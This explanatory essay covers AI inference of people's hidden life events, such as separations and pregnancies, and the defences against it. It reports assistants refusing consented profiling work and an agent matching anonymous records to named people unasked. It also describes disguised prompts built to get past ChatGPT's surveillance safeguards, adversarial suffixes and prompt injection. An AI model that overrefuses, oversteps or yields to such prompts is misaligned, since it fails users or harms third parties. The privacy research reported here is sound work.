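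Employers were buying such inferences before today's chatbots existed. In 2018 *The Washington Post* described Predictim, a start-up whose software scanned babysitters' social media posts and rated their risk of drug abuse, bullying and a bad attitude. The sitters had to agree to the scan, but refusing would have made them look as if they had something to hide. Facebook and Twitter restricted the company's access after the publicity.

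Some people have acted on chatbot guesses that had no evidence behind them. In May 2025 a Greek man told a morning television programme that his wife had filed for divorce after she showed ChatGPT a picture of the grounds in his coffee cup and it described an affair. Only his account is public. If it is accurate, the coffee grounds had a likelihood ratio of 1, since they look the same whether or not someone is unfaithful. In 2023 a lecturer in Texas pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT, which wrongly answered that it had written them, and he threatened to withhold their grades. Several students had to prove they had done their own work.

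Nobody knows how common this is. Companies can report only the misuse they notice, and a classmate who asks once and keeps the answer to himself won't appear in a threat report. Also, in most of the known cases, the model did something other than infer a hidden life event. These cases show that people with bad motives use these tools, but not how many use them to find out about a separation or a pregnancy.

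Chen and colleagues analysed the reaction to a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled information about students without permission. The post drew more than 13,000 likes and 2,159 comments. With a language model's help, the researchers sorted the comments by emotion, perceived risk, reported harm and the protection people wanted. Most of the relevant comments expressed direct concern, and helplessness was a common theme. People who comment on such a post are more likely to be upset than those who don't, so the comments are better evidence of what people object to than of how widespread the objections are.

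### Uses that most people accept

A person may want to know what strangers could work out about them. Chen and colleagues argue that since people can rarely prevent the collection of public data, they need to know what has leaked, from where, and how serious it is. The researchers present IcebergExplorer, the agent that profiled 30 academics, as a tool for such audits. If Dorota ran such an agent on herself in April, she might learn that her sister's comment revealed more than her own posts did.

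Journalists investigate people who do not want to be investigated. In 2018 the research group Bellingcat used open sources and leaked databases to identify two Russian intelligence officers suspected of the Salisbury poisonings. Many readers who would object to a dossier on Dorota would defend this investigation, because the men were accused of committing a serious crime for a state.

People also check strangers for their own safety. A woman who has met a man online may want to know whether his job is real, whether his photographs belong to someone else, and whether he has been violent. Since 2014, people in England and Wales have been able to ask the police whether a partner has an abusive past, under a scheme usually called Clare's Law. The police look into who is asking and why, and disclose information only if they judge it necessary to protect someone.

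### Why a model cannot tell who is asking

A chatbot usually has to decide without any such check. A question about whether a man called Marek is really single could come from a woman he is dating, an ex-partner who has been harassing him, or Marek himself. The wording and the correct answer could be the same in all three cases. The cases differ in the asker's purpose and in whether Marek has consented, and the chatbot can't determine either from the wording alone.

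An asker's stated purpose is one more cue to whether they are honest. Suppose 90% of honest askers give a good reason and 60% of dishonest ones do. A good reason then multiplies the odds that someone is honest by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which is a small change. Once dishonest askers learn that a good reason helps, more of them will give one, and the ratio will fall towards 1.

A developer can still choose a policy by considering everyone who is likely to send a given request. Let *q* be the share of askers who would do harm with the answer, *H* the average harm each of them would do, and *B* the average benefit to each of the others. Refusing does more good than answering when

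*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*, or equivalently *q* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

In an invented example, two people ask a model about a woman named Dorota. One asks for the address of the clinic where she works. If a harmful asker could do four times as much harm with the answer as an ordinary asker would gain, the model should answer unless more than a fifth of askers are harmful. The other asks whether she now lives without her husband. If the potential harm is 200 times the benefit, the threshold falls to 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the model should refuse even if 99 out of 100 askers are harmless.

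Nobody has measured *q* for such questions, and weighing the harm a stalker causes against a curious classmate's satisfaction requires a moral judgement. But the formula shows why a developer can reasonably refuse a question that most people ask innocently, and why the refusal will frustrate many of them.

### What the providers' rules cover

AI companies publish two kinds of rules. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the product, and they can lose their accounts for breaking it. A second document describes how the company wants the model to behave, including when it should decline. A model can still answer a request that breaches the usage policy.

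OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". They also ban classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which explicitly includes inferring sensitive attributes. They allow inferring people's emotions at work or in education only for medical or safety reasons. Customers need OpenAI's approval for law enforcement and intelligence uses, and a human must review high-stakes automated decisions in areas such as employment and insurance.

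These rules go further than the law in some respects. European data protection law probably does not bind the classmate, but the ban on profiling applies to any user. The forecasting firm that sells Ines's manager an estimate of whether Ines is pregnant would break the rule on sensitive attributes even if every post it used was public. But Ines and Dorota have no part in enforcing the rules. OpenAI decides whether to close an account, and it does not promise in its policies to tell people that a user has profiled them.

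The rules apply less clearly to Dorota's separation, because they don't define "private or sensitive" and someone who infers it from public holiday photographs might not consider it private. The ban on inferring sensitive attributes, on the other hand, is too broad, because it makes no exception for consent. Read literally, it would stop a woman from asking what her own posts reveal about her health. OpenAI presumably does not intend that, and it can approve exceptions for specific partners, but an individual checking her own posts is unlikely to apply for one.

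OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, covered such requests from its first version, published in May 2024. That version told models to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online, and not to compile information that would let someone build an extensive profile of a private individual. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), listed preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals, and "others" includes Dorota when someone else asks about her.

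On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social norms. Social norms are relevant here because the usual objection to inferring a separation is that it breaks a norm about who should tell whom.

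The values can also conflict. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the new approach, and the classmate's intent is to learn about Dorota's marriage. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions in detail and finds them similar in practice, so the update may have changed little about how models treat such questions. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teaches a model little about difficult cases, such as a question from someone who might be a worried date or a jealous ex.

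Anthropic's usage policy, effective September 2025, forbids collecting private information such as health data without permission, and tracking someone's location, emotional state or communications without their consent. The company's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and act, lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the considerations Claude should weigh. It suggests imagining everyone who might send a particular message and asking which response would be best for the whole group. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a thousand means harm, while others are worth answering even if most senders do. The threshold above applies the same reasoning with specific numbers.

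Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI, last revised in December 2024, bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent and using personal data without "legally required consent". The second ban applies only where the law requires consent, which it probably does not for the classmate's private curiosity. A single question about Dorota may not count as monitoring her either. Google allows exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes, and where the public benefit outweighs the harm, so journalism may qualify.

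### How often assistants refuse

In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues tried to compile profiles of members of their own team, using only each person's public material. Everyone profiled had agreed, but Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, often refused. The researchers then built their own software around language models. It started from a name and produced what they call a surprisingly rich profile. They excluded sensitive inferences, so the profiles covered subjects such as jobs, education and publications.

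The refusals protected nobody, since everyone concerned had consented. A small university team still got the result another way, though someone who cannot program, such as a jealous ex-husband, would have found that harder. Lin and colleagues describe their findings as qualitative and do not measure how often the assistants refused, so their evidence supports nothing more precise than "often".

Chen and colleagues found a much weaker barrier, with refusals falling to 0% for most of the models they tested once web search was on. Ideally, models would refuse more often with search on, because it makes them far more useful to someone investigating a stranger. They may comply because a request to look somebody up resembles an ordinary search. Answering such a request doesn't always intrude on someone's privacy, though, since the model may return only a job title and a list of publications.

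Hussain studied requests for help with surveillance in general, using ChatGPT's ordinary web page between March and May 2026. Of 110 requests, 55 stated a surveillance task plainly and 55 used wording designed to get past the model's safeguards. A person read every response. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the plain requests (60%) and 40 of the disguised ones (73%). Some answers contained a refusal but then gave detailed instructions anyway, so a program that searches for words of refusal could easily miscount them. The answers rarely mentioned OpenAI's policies or suggested an alternative that would respect people's privacy.

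These percentages do not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance, as the paper stresses. Hussain developed the requests by trying them on ChatGPT and adjusting them, aiming to show what kinds of harmful answer are possible. Only 17 of the 110 concerned profiling, locating or identifying individuals. Many of the rest were about cameras, software or disinformation, and some resembled ordinary technical work, such as a facial recognition system with several cameras. Most requests of this kind are for help building something, whereas the classmate wants an answer about one woman.

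Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the first versions of the study's disguised requests, which Hussain then revised by hand. The drafts were useful to a safety researcher, but someone planning real surveillance could have asked for the same help.

Each of the three studies tested different products with different requests, and its refusal rate applies only to that combination, so their results can differ without conflicting. None of them asked assistants to infer an unannounced separation or pregnancy about a person who had not consented. The published evidence does not show whether assistants more often refuse or answer such questions.

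Refusing single requests is a weak barrier, because an investigation can consist of many steps that each look harmless. Agents also sometimes make links that nobody requested, which leaves no suspicious request to refuse. Ko and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 matched anonymous records to named people during routine analysis.

### Whether assistants should help

In the questionnaire at the end of the Mass Profiling study, after participants had read dossiers about themselves, 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people and 14% thought they should usually help, 爱范儿 reports. The other 44% chose neither. These participants knew better than most people what a profile can contain, but many had just been startled by their own. They had also agreed to let researchers investigate them, so the general public might be stricter.

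The strongest argument for refusing is that Dorota is not part of the conversation. An assistant normally balances a user's wishes against risks the user has accepted, but Dorota has accepted none. She can't correct a wrong guess or explain that her husband works abroad, and she will never learn that the classmate asked. A permissive policy also affects anyone else a user is curious about.

Those who favour helping can argue that people refused by one model can often get the answer another way. People can ask an open model such as Llama 3 70B, which is good at inferring personal attributes, and wealthy people can still hire investigators. Refusals by the best-known assistants would therefore mainly affect people with little money or technical skill, including a woman who wants to check the background of someone she is dating.

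How much this matters depends on who gives up after a refusal. If harmful and harmless askers are equally likely to find the answer elsewhere, refusing prevents less harm but also loses less benefit, and the threshold doesn't change. But stalkers are probably more persistent. Suppose 90% of them find the answer about Dorota elsewhere, compared with 50% of other askers. Refusing a stalker then prevents, on average, harm equal to 20 times an ordinary asker's benefit instead of 200, while refusing an ordinary asker loses half that benefit. The threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.5/(0.5 + 20), or 2.4%. If 1% of askers are dangerous, this adjustment makes answering the better policy instead of refusing.

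That calculation includes only askers who mean harm. A classmate who is merely curious can also damage Dorota's life by passing on what he learns. Many such people would give up after one refusal, so including them strengthens the case for refusing.

An assistant could help to verify what a person has stated publicly, such as an employer or a qualification, and decline to guess at what the person has kept quiet. The accepted uses mostly require facts other than hidden life events, such as whether a physiotherapist has moved out or an employee is pregnant. Somebody meeting a stranger needs to know whether he is who he claims to be and whether he is dangerous, and a journalist needs evidence of wrongdoing.

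The man who claims to be single is a difficult exception. His date has a good reason to ask whether he is married, but answering might require the same kind of inference that would expose Dorota. The assistant could check his claim against what he has published under his own name, without drawing inferences from his relatives' comments, but this would sometimes fail to expose a liar. Much of the disagreement between those who want assistants to refuse and those who want them to help is about whether that is acceptable.

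Consent is easier to establish when people ask about themselves. A company could let a user connect her own accounts and analyse only those, instead of taking her word for who she is. This would exclude most of what others have published about her, such as the race results in Dorota's case. To include that material, an audit would have to search the web for a name, and the company would first need to confirm that the name was hers.

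### Proposals for testing before release

Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a priority form of misuse, and to test models for this misuse before release, as they already do for cyberattacks. Developers usually publish such test results in a *system card*, a document describing a new model's abilities and risks.

Some system cards already include related tests. In its February 2025 card for Deep Research, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent could assemble scattered personal details and reported how well it followed the company's rules on personal data. In its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported tests of whether the model would carry out surveillance and unauthorised data collection while operating a computer. Both companies measured whether the model complied with bad requests, but not how much it could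 find out about an ordinary person if it did. Measuring that would be closer to how developers test for cyberattack skills. Paleka and colleagues were still calling for such tests in December 2026, which suggests that they had not become routine.

Their own study could serve as a model. Producing new dossiers on 89 volunteers would cost about $9,000, which is little for a leading developer. It would be harder to find volunteers who resemble the public and have secrets they are willing to have tested. Companies would also need to score false claims, which the SopriBench test on invented users did not do.

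It is less obvious how a company should respond to a bad result. It cannot remove a model's ability to profile people without also removing its ability to research a subject, because both consist of searching, comparing sources and drawing conclusions. A test could still show how much protection a product needs around the model. For instance, a provider could look for accounts that investigate many unrelated people, which would catch an employer compiling dossiers on 1,000 staff. This would do little to stop a controlling ex-husband who asks about one woman, and the provider would have to examine its users' conversations, including those of people checking what strangers can learn about them.

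## Leaving fewer cues: rewriting, decoys and limits on access

A refusal protects Dorota only from people whose assistant refuses. Another approach is to leave fewer cues for any model or human reader. The simplest way is never to mention the private fact, and an assistant that writes messages for its user can follow the same rule, but this achieves less than one might hope.

### Why leaving out the name is not enough

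Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested in *InferPriv* whether an assistant that uses its memory of a user's life to answer routine messages gives away things the user would want to keep private. They wrote memories for ten invented people, then added records of one sensitive fact at a time, from a list of ten that included pregnancy, diabetes, gout, religion and money trouble. For each person and fact, the assistant had to answer ten ordinary messages, such as an invitation to a company dinner or a question about hotel rooms. Excluding implausible combinations, such as pregnant men, left 950 cases.

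A second model played a curious recipient, who saw the assistant's reply but not the memories and made up to three guesses about the sender. The researchers were looking for *inferential leakage*, which occurs when a text gives a fact away through its cues though it never names the fact. Counting correct guesses would overstate it, because a recipient who guessed pregnancy every time would be right about every pregnant user. The assistant therefore also answered each message from the same memory without the sensitive records, and the researchers subtracted the guesses made in that condition:

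inferential leakage = share of cases guessed when the secret is in memory − share of cases guessed when it is not

If the recipient guessed pregnancy in 30 of 100 cases with the records and in 5 of 100 without them, the leakage would be 25%. The researchers counted only cases where the assistant could do its task without using the sensitive records.

Suppose Ines's assistant has her antenatal records in its memory, and a colleague organising a company dinner asks whether she needs anything. The assistant asks for fully cooked food and an alcohol-free drink, without using the word "pregnant". Huang and colleagues associate both requests with correct guesses of pregnancy. The alcohol-free drink alone would be a weak cue, since replies for Muslim users also asked for one, but the colleague receives both requests in one message.

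The table shows how often replies named the fact and how often the recipient inferred it within three guesses, with and without an instruction not to overshare.

| Model | Named, no instruction | Inferred, no instruction | Named, with instruction | Inferred, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
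| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the instruction, three models named the fact in under 1% of cases, but the recipient could still infer it in 16% to 25%. Most records in the assistant's memory named the condition, but deleting those words only reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's leakage on the recipient's first guess from 21.0% to 20.6%. The remaining details, such as a list of medical supplies, were enough for the assistant to work out what the user might need.

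These figures are a worst case, because the assistant wrote five replies to each message and a case counted as a leak if any of them gave the fact away. A real user sends one reply. Where the reported rate is 25%, the rate for single replies would be about 6% if the five leaked independently and 25% if they always leaked together, so the true rate lies between the two. The simulated recipient was also told to look for private attributes, which most colleagues don't do. The test does not measure precision, since it includes no women who ask for cooked food and soft drinks for other reasons.

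Many of the revealing details came from assistants giving help that nobody had asked for. In one case, an assistant asked a hotel for a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin. Huang and colleagues suggest asking only whether the room has a refrigerator. They also suggest removing sensitive memories that a task does not need, having a second model rewrite the reply, and asking the user to approve risky messages. They did not test these remedies.

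Each remedy has a drawback that the benchmark would not measure, because its score for useful replies covers only needs stated explicitly in the memory. An assistant that never mentioned cooked food would lose no points, but Ines might have nothing to eat at the dinner. Asking for her approval avoids that problem but gives her back some of the work she had delegated.

### Leaks through an assistant's searches

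An assistant can leak cues before it replies, because a search engine receives its queries. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to combine private company documents with web pages. An adversary model tried to infer what the documents contained from the agent's web queries alone, which a search provider or browser extension might also see.

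In one example, an agent searches twice for a supermarket's growth in online traffic in 2020. It finds the figure, 15%, in a private file and uses it in a third query, about something else. Each query looks harmless, but together they suggest that the supermarket's traffic grew by 15%.

Asking the agents to protect privacy worked for only some models. Training an agent only to answer correctly made the leaks worse, since putting private details into a query often helps to find the right page. Gurung and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a penalty for revealing queries. The share of tasks with a leak fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, and the share of correct answers rose from 48.7% to 58.1%.

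The researchers call their set-up a stress test because the adversary sees every query. They did not use personal records, but queries could expose private information in the same way if Ines asked an assistant to plan a work trip. If the assistant searched for airline rules on flying in late pregnancy and then for hotels near a particular conference, the search provider could probably infer that she was pregnant and where she was going. Ines can't do much about this because she never sees the queries, and only the developer can train the model differently.

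### Rewriting text against a simulated reader

People can check their own posts in a similar way. After showing how well models infer personal attributes from Reddit comments, Staab and colleagues developed a method that uses the same ability to protect writers. One model reads a draft and tries to guess personal facts about the author. Another rewrites the passages that supported the guess, and the two repeat the process.

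Suppose Dorota drafts a post saying she is "learning to cook for two." A simulated reader might flag the phrase because her family used to have three members. The rewriting model could then offer "learning some new recipes" as a replacement. Software that only removes names and places would have left the sentence unchanged.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) refined this method in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. Their version, TRACE, also uses a small open model to find the words that a model gives the most weight when it is about to guess. The rewriting model receives those words together with the simulated reader's reasoning, so it can edit more precisely.

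The table shows how often two models still guessed correctly on the invented SynthPAI comments after GPT-4o had rewritten them.

| Model making the guesses | Original text | Staab and colleagues' method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% |

In an earlier test on these comments, guesses were still 62% accurate after a commercial service masked identifying words. TRACE did not always outperform the older method. On another set of invented comments, with GPT-4o both rewriting and guessing, the older method did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 25.7%, compared with 26.7% for TRACE.

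Rewriting worked well on relationship status, the attribute closest to Dorota's case. An older Llama model guessed it correctly for 36 of 63 texts before rewriting and for 18 (29%) afterwards, not much better than blind guessing among four answers. Accuracy on location fell further, from 74% to 7%, because a blind guess at a city is almost always wrong. Accuracy on gender fell only from 79% to 53%, because half of all blind guesses are right.

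Yan and colleagues had a language model score each rewritten text for preserved meaning, readability and invented content. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older method scored 91.7 out of 100, and guesses were still 37.1% accurate. TRACE lowered accuracy to 26.9% but scored only 80.8. These scores may not reflect what matters to the person who wrote the text. Dorota's friends would probably rather read about cooking for two than about new recipes, and if all her posts were rewritten this way, they would no longer sound like her.

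Yan and colleagues also tried adding a short string of characters to the end of otherwise unchanged text. A program searches for a string that makes a model begin its answer with a refusal such as "I cannot". On open models, this cut the share of correct guesses from 50–57% to under 7%. Some models answer even after starting to refuse, so for one of these the researchers searched for a string that led to a wrong answer instead. Finding the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which the leading companies do not provide for their newest systems.

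This protection is fragile because an observer can delete the odd characters at the end of a post before giving it to a model, and a human reader can ignore them. Chen and colleagues examined a related defence for individuals that uses *prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in a text to change the behaviour of a model that reads it. Someone could put such instructions on their own web page to confuse an agent that is building a profile. But criminals use the same technique to hijack agents, so developers train models to ignore instructions on web pages. This defence is therefore likely to weaken as agents become safer.

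All these tests concern lasting attributes in a single text. Part of the evidence of Dorota's separation is the absence of an anniversary post, and a tool cannot rewrite a post that does not exist. It could only advise her to post something, which would mean pretending that the marriage was intact.

### Warnings before people post

A warning leaves the decision to the person posting. *A Field Trial of Privacy Nudges for Facebook* (Wang, Leon and colleagues, 2014) tested two kinds with 28 Facebook users over six weeks. One reminded people who could see a post by showing them a few of those people's profile pictures. The other delayed publication for several seconds so that they could cancel. The reminders seemed able to prevent unintended disclosures without much trouble for users. Participants found the delay both useful and annoying.

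A warning based on a language model can point to particular phrases in a draft. Dou, Krsek and colleagues, in *Reducing Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures with Language Models* (2024), trained a model to find 19 kinds of personal disclosure. They tested it with 21 Reddit users, 82% of whom viewed it positively. They also trained a model to suggest vaguer wording, such as "a teenage girl" in place of an exact age and sex.

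A warning about disclosures catches only some of the cues. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4's guesses were still 47% accurate after rewriting the disclosures that this kind of tool finds. Rewriting the same comments against a simulated reader lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 26%. The comparison is rough because the guessing models differ, but one would expect a gap, since a phrase like "learning to cook for two" can hint at a marriage without disclosing it.

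To warn Dorota about that sentence, a tool would need a record that her family once had three members. To warn her about this summer's holiday photographs, it would have to compare them with nine earlier summers, the club's results and her sister's comments. It would therefore have to build a dossier on her and keep it up to date. Unless the tool ran entirely on her own device, the company operating it would then hold the inference she wants nobody to make.

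Small models may make it practical to remove personal information from text on the user's own computer. In *Rescriber* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested a browser extension that finds personal information in what people type to chatbots and offers to remove it. Their 12 participants rated a version using the open model Llama 3 8B, which can run on a good laptop, about as highly as one using GPT-4o. But the ratings don't show whether the tool missed anything, and people who feel protected may share more.

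Awareness tools such as Priva-See show people what a model can already infer about them. None of these studies shows that people's secrets were safer months later. Users also have to read each warning while thinking about something else, such as a birthday party, and they soon stop reading warnings that appear too often.

### False traces

A person can add false cues instead of removing true ones. Paleka and colleagues tried this with one volunteer in their study of AI-written dossiers, according to 爱范儿. The researchers planted information online that they could control and later undo. A paper's acknowledgements included thanks to a girlfriend who didn't exist. The volunteer's social media profiles gave a false birth year and home town, and LinkedIn showed slightly altered internship dates.

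The agent compared sources and wrote in the dossier that the volunteer was deliberately obscuring his traces in a minor way. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and the agent spent just an extra 5% of its budget checking her. At about $100 a dossier, that lie would have cost an investigator about $5.

This test had one volunteer and added only one line to an acknowledgement, so it can't show that decoys never work. Costs also vary between runs of the same agent, so the 5% may be partly due to chance. But the reason the decoy failed probably applies more widely. A false birth year conflicts with school records, old birthday wishes and friends' ages, and an agent that compares sources can easily find the conflict. To prevent this, the person has to keep every false trace consistent with everything true that is already online, including what other people wrote.

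A failed decoy can also make matters worse. A reader who learns from a dossier that someone is hiding something has a reason to look harder, and may mistake an honest error in an old profile for a lie. The decoy also misleads people who were never a threat. A recruiter might notice the altered internship dates and reject the volunteer, and a real woman with the invented girlfriend's name might end up in a stranger's dossier.

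Dorota could repost a photo of herself with her husband from an earlier summer. The photo would mislead her running partners as well as the old classmate, and her husband would have to go along with it. When she announced the separation, her friends would learn that she had deceived them too, which would be much harder to explain than silence.

### Limits set by platforms and phones

Companies that store the traces can make them harder to collect. *Profiling for Pennies* attributes the exposure to six properties of public information, including how long it persists and how easily items can be linked. In the study, Chen and colleagues propose that institutions remove metadata from the information they publish and make records harder to connect. A running club, for example, could list only initials or take down results after a season.

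Platforms can restrict bulk access by capping how many profiles an account can open. Such caps matter because scrapers can abuse useful features. Facebook once let users find friends by uploading phone numbers, and by 2019 scrapers had used this to link numbers to the accounts of about 533 million people. In 2022, Ireland's data protection regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €265 million over the scraping.

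A cap on page views, like an AI provider's search for suspicious accounts, works much better against bulk profiling than against a classmate interested in one woman. An agent that opens 40 pages about Dorota resembles a person browsing for an evening, and requiring visitors to log in doesn't stop a user who lets the agent use his own account.

Many websites also refuse visits from AI agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) covered the most popular websites and a sample of obscure ones, and found that about one in five refused an agent that declared itself to be AI. Most of the refusals were not stated in any published policy, and they disappeared when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser. A few intermediary companies made most of these decisions, based on the name the agent gave, which nobody could verify.

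Sites that refuse AI agents end up turning away those that identify themselves honestly and letting in those that lie, which is the opposite of what would protect Dorota. Refusals also interfere with harmless requests. On most of the affected pages, the refusal changed what the agent told its user, so somebody asking for a clinic's opening hours might get a worse answer. The sites may also lose visitors who rely on assistants.

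Limits on metadata are more precise. Phones can store a photo's location in the image file, and the large social networks generally remove it before showing the photo to others. Authors don't have to do anything, and few of them miss the information. But platforms also add metadata. A 2022 regulation requires Chinese platforms such as Rednote to show the region each user is posting from, and users can't switch the label off. If Dorota's husband lived in China and moved to another province, his posts would show it.

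Apple's and Google's phone operating systems now let people share selected photos with an app instead of the whole library, and an approximate location instead of an exact one. Recent iPhones also let people share only chosen contacts, or allow an app to add calendar entries without reading the existing ones. Priva-See used these same four kinds of data.

Permissions matter more now because companies can do more with the data. Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026), a report on the Priva-See study, explains that older advertising trackers relied on structured data such as coordinates and purchase histories. Models can also read photographs and free text. Someone who gave an app access to their whole calendar ten years ago to schedule meetings may not have considered that software would one day read the entries for signs of illness.

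Choosing permissions takes little effort, since people decide once per app and phone makers have already built the controls. But permissions don't limit what an app's company infers from the data once the app has it. They also don't apply to a relative's phone. The Priva-See participant whose calendar mentioned an ultrasound was revealing something about a sister-in-law, whose own settings made no difference.

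### What other people publish

No tool that Dorota could install would affect the running club's results or the sister's comment. How much they matter depends on what she can remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of couples in her position have recently separated. Together, the two traces she left herself multiply the odds of a separation by 10, and the two that came from other people multiply them by 8. An observer with all four would put the probability of a separation at 62%. If Dorota had left neither of hers, the probability would be 14%.

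Reducing the suspicion from 62% to 14% is probably worth some effort, since the lower figure is much easier to dismiss. It is still seven times the base rate, and the calculation assumes that nobody kept copies of her earlier posts.

Dorota's sister could use a rewriting tool or a warning, but she would be doing the work for Dorota's benefit. She would also have to realize that her compliment about a new place is a cue. Warnings designed for authors look for facts about the author, so they would have to change to protect a third person. An assistant answering the sister's messages could also leak facts about Dorota. InferPriv did not test for this, because it checked only whether replies exposed the user.

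Platforms usually let people delete comments under their own posts and remove tags that name them. They rarely let people remove what others write about them elsewhere, and a general power to do so would also let politicians delete criticism.

Dorota can ask her sister to delete the comment and the club secretary to edit the results. Her sister already knows about the separation and would probably delete the comment within minutes. The secretary does not know, and he has no reason to edit the results unless she gives him one. If she asks him to leave out her surname, he may well wonder what has happened at home.
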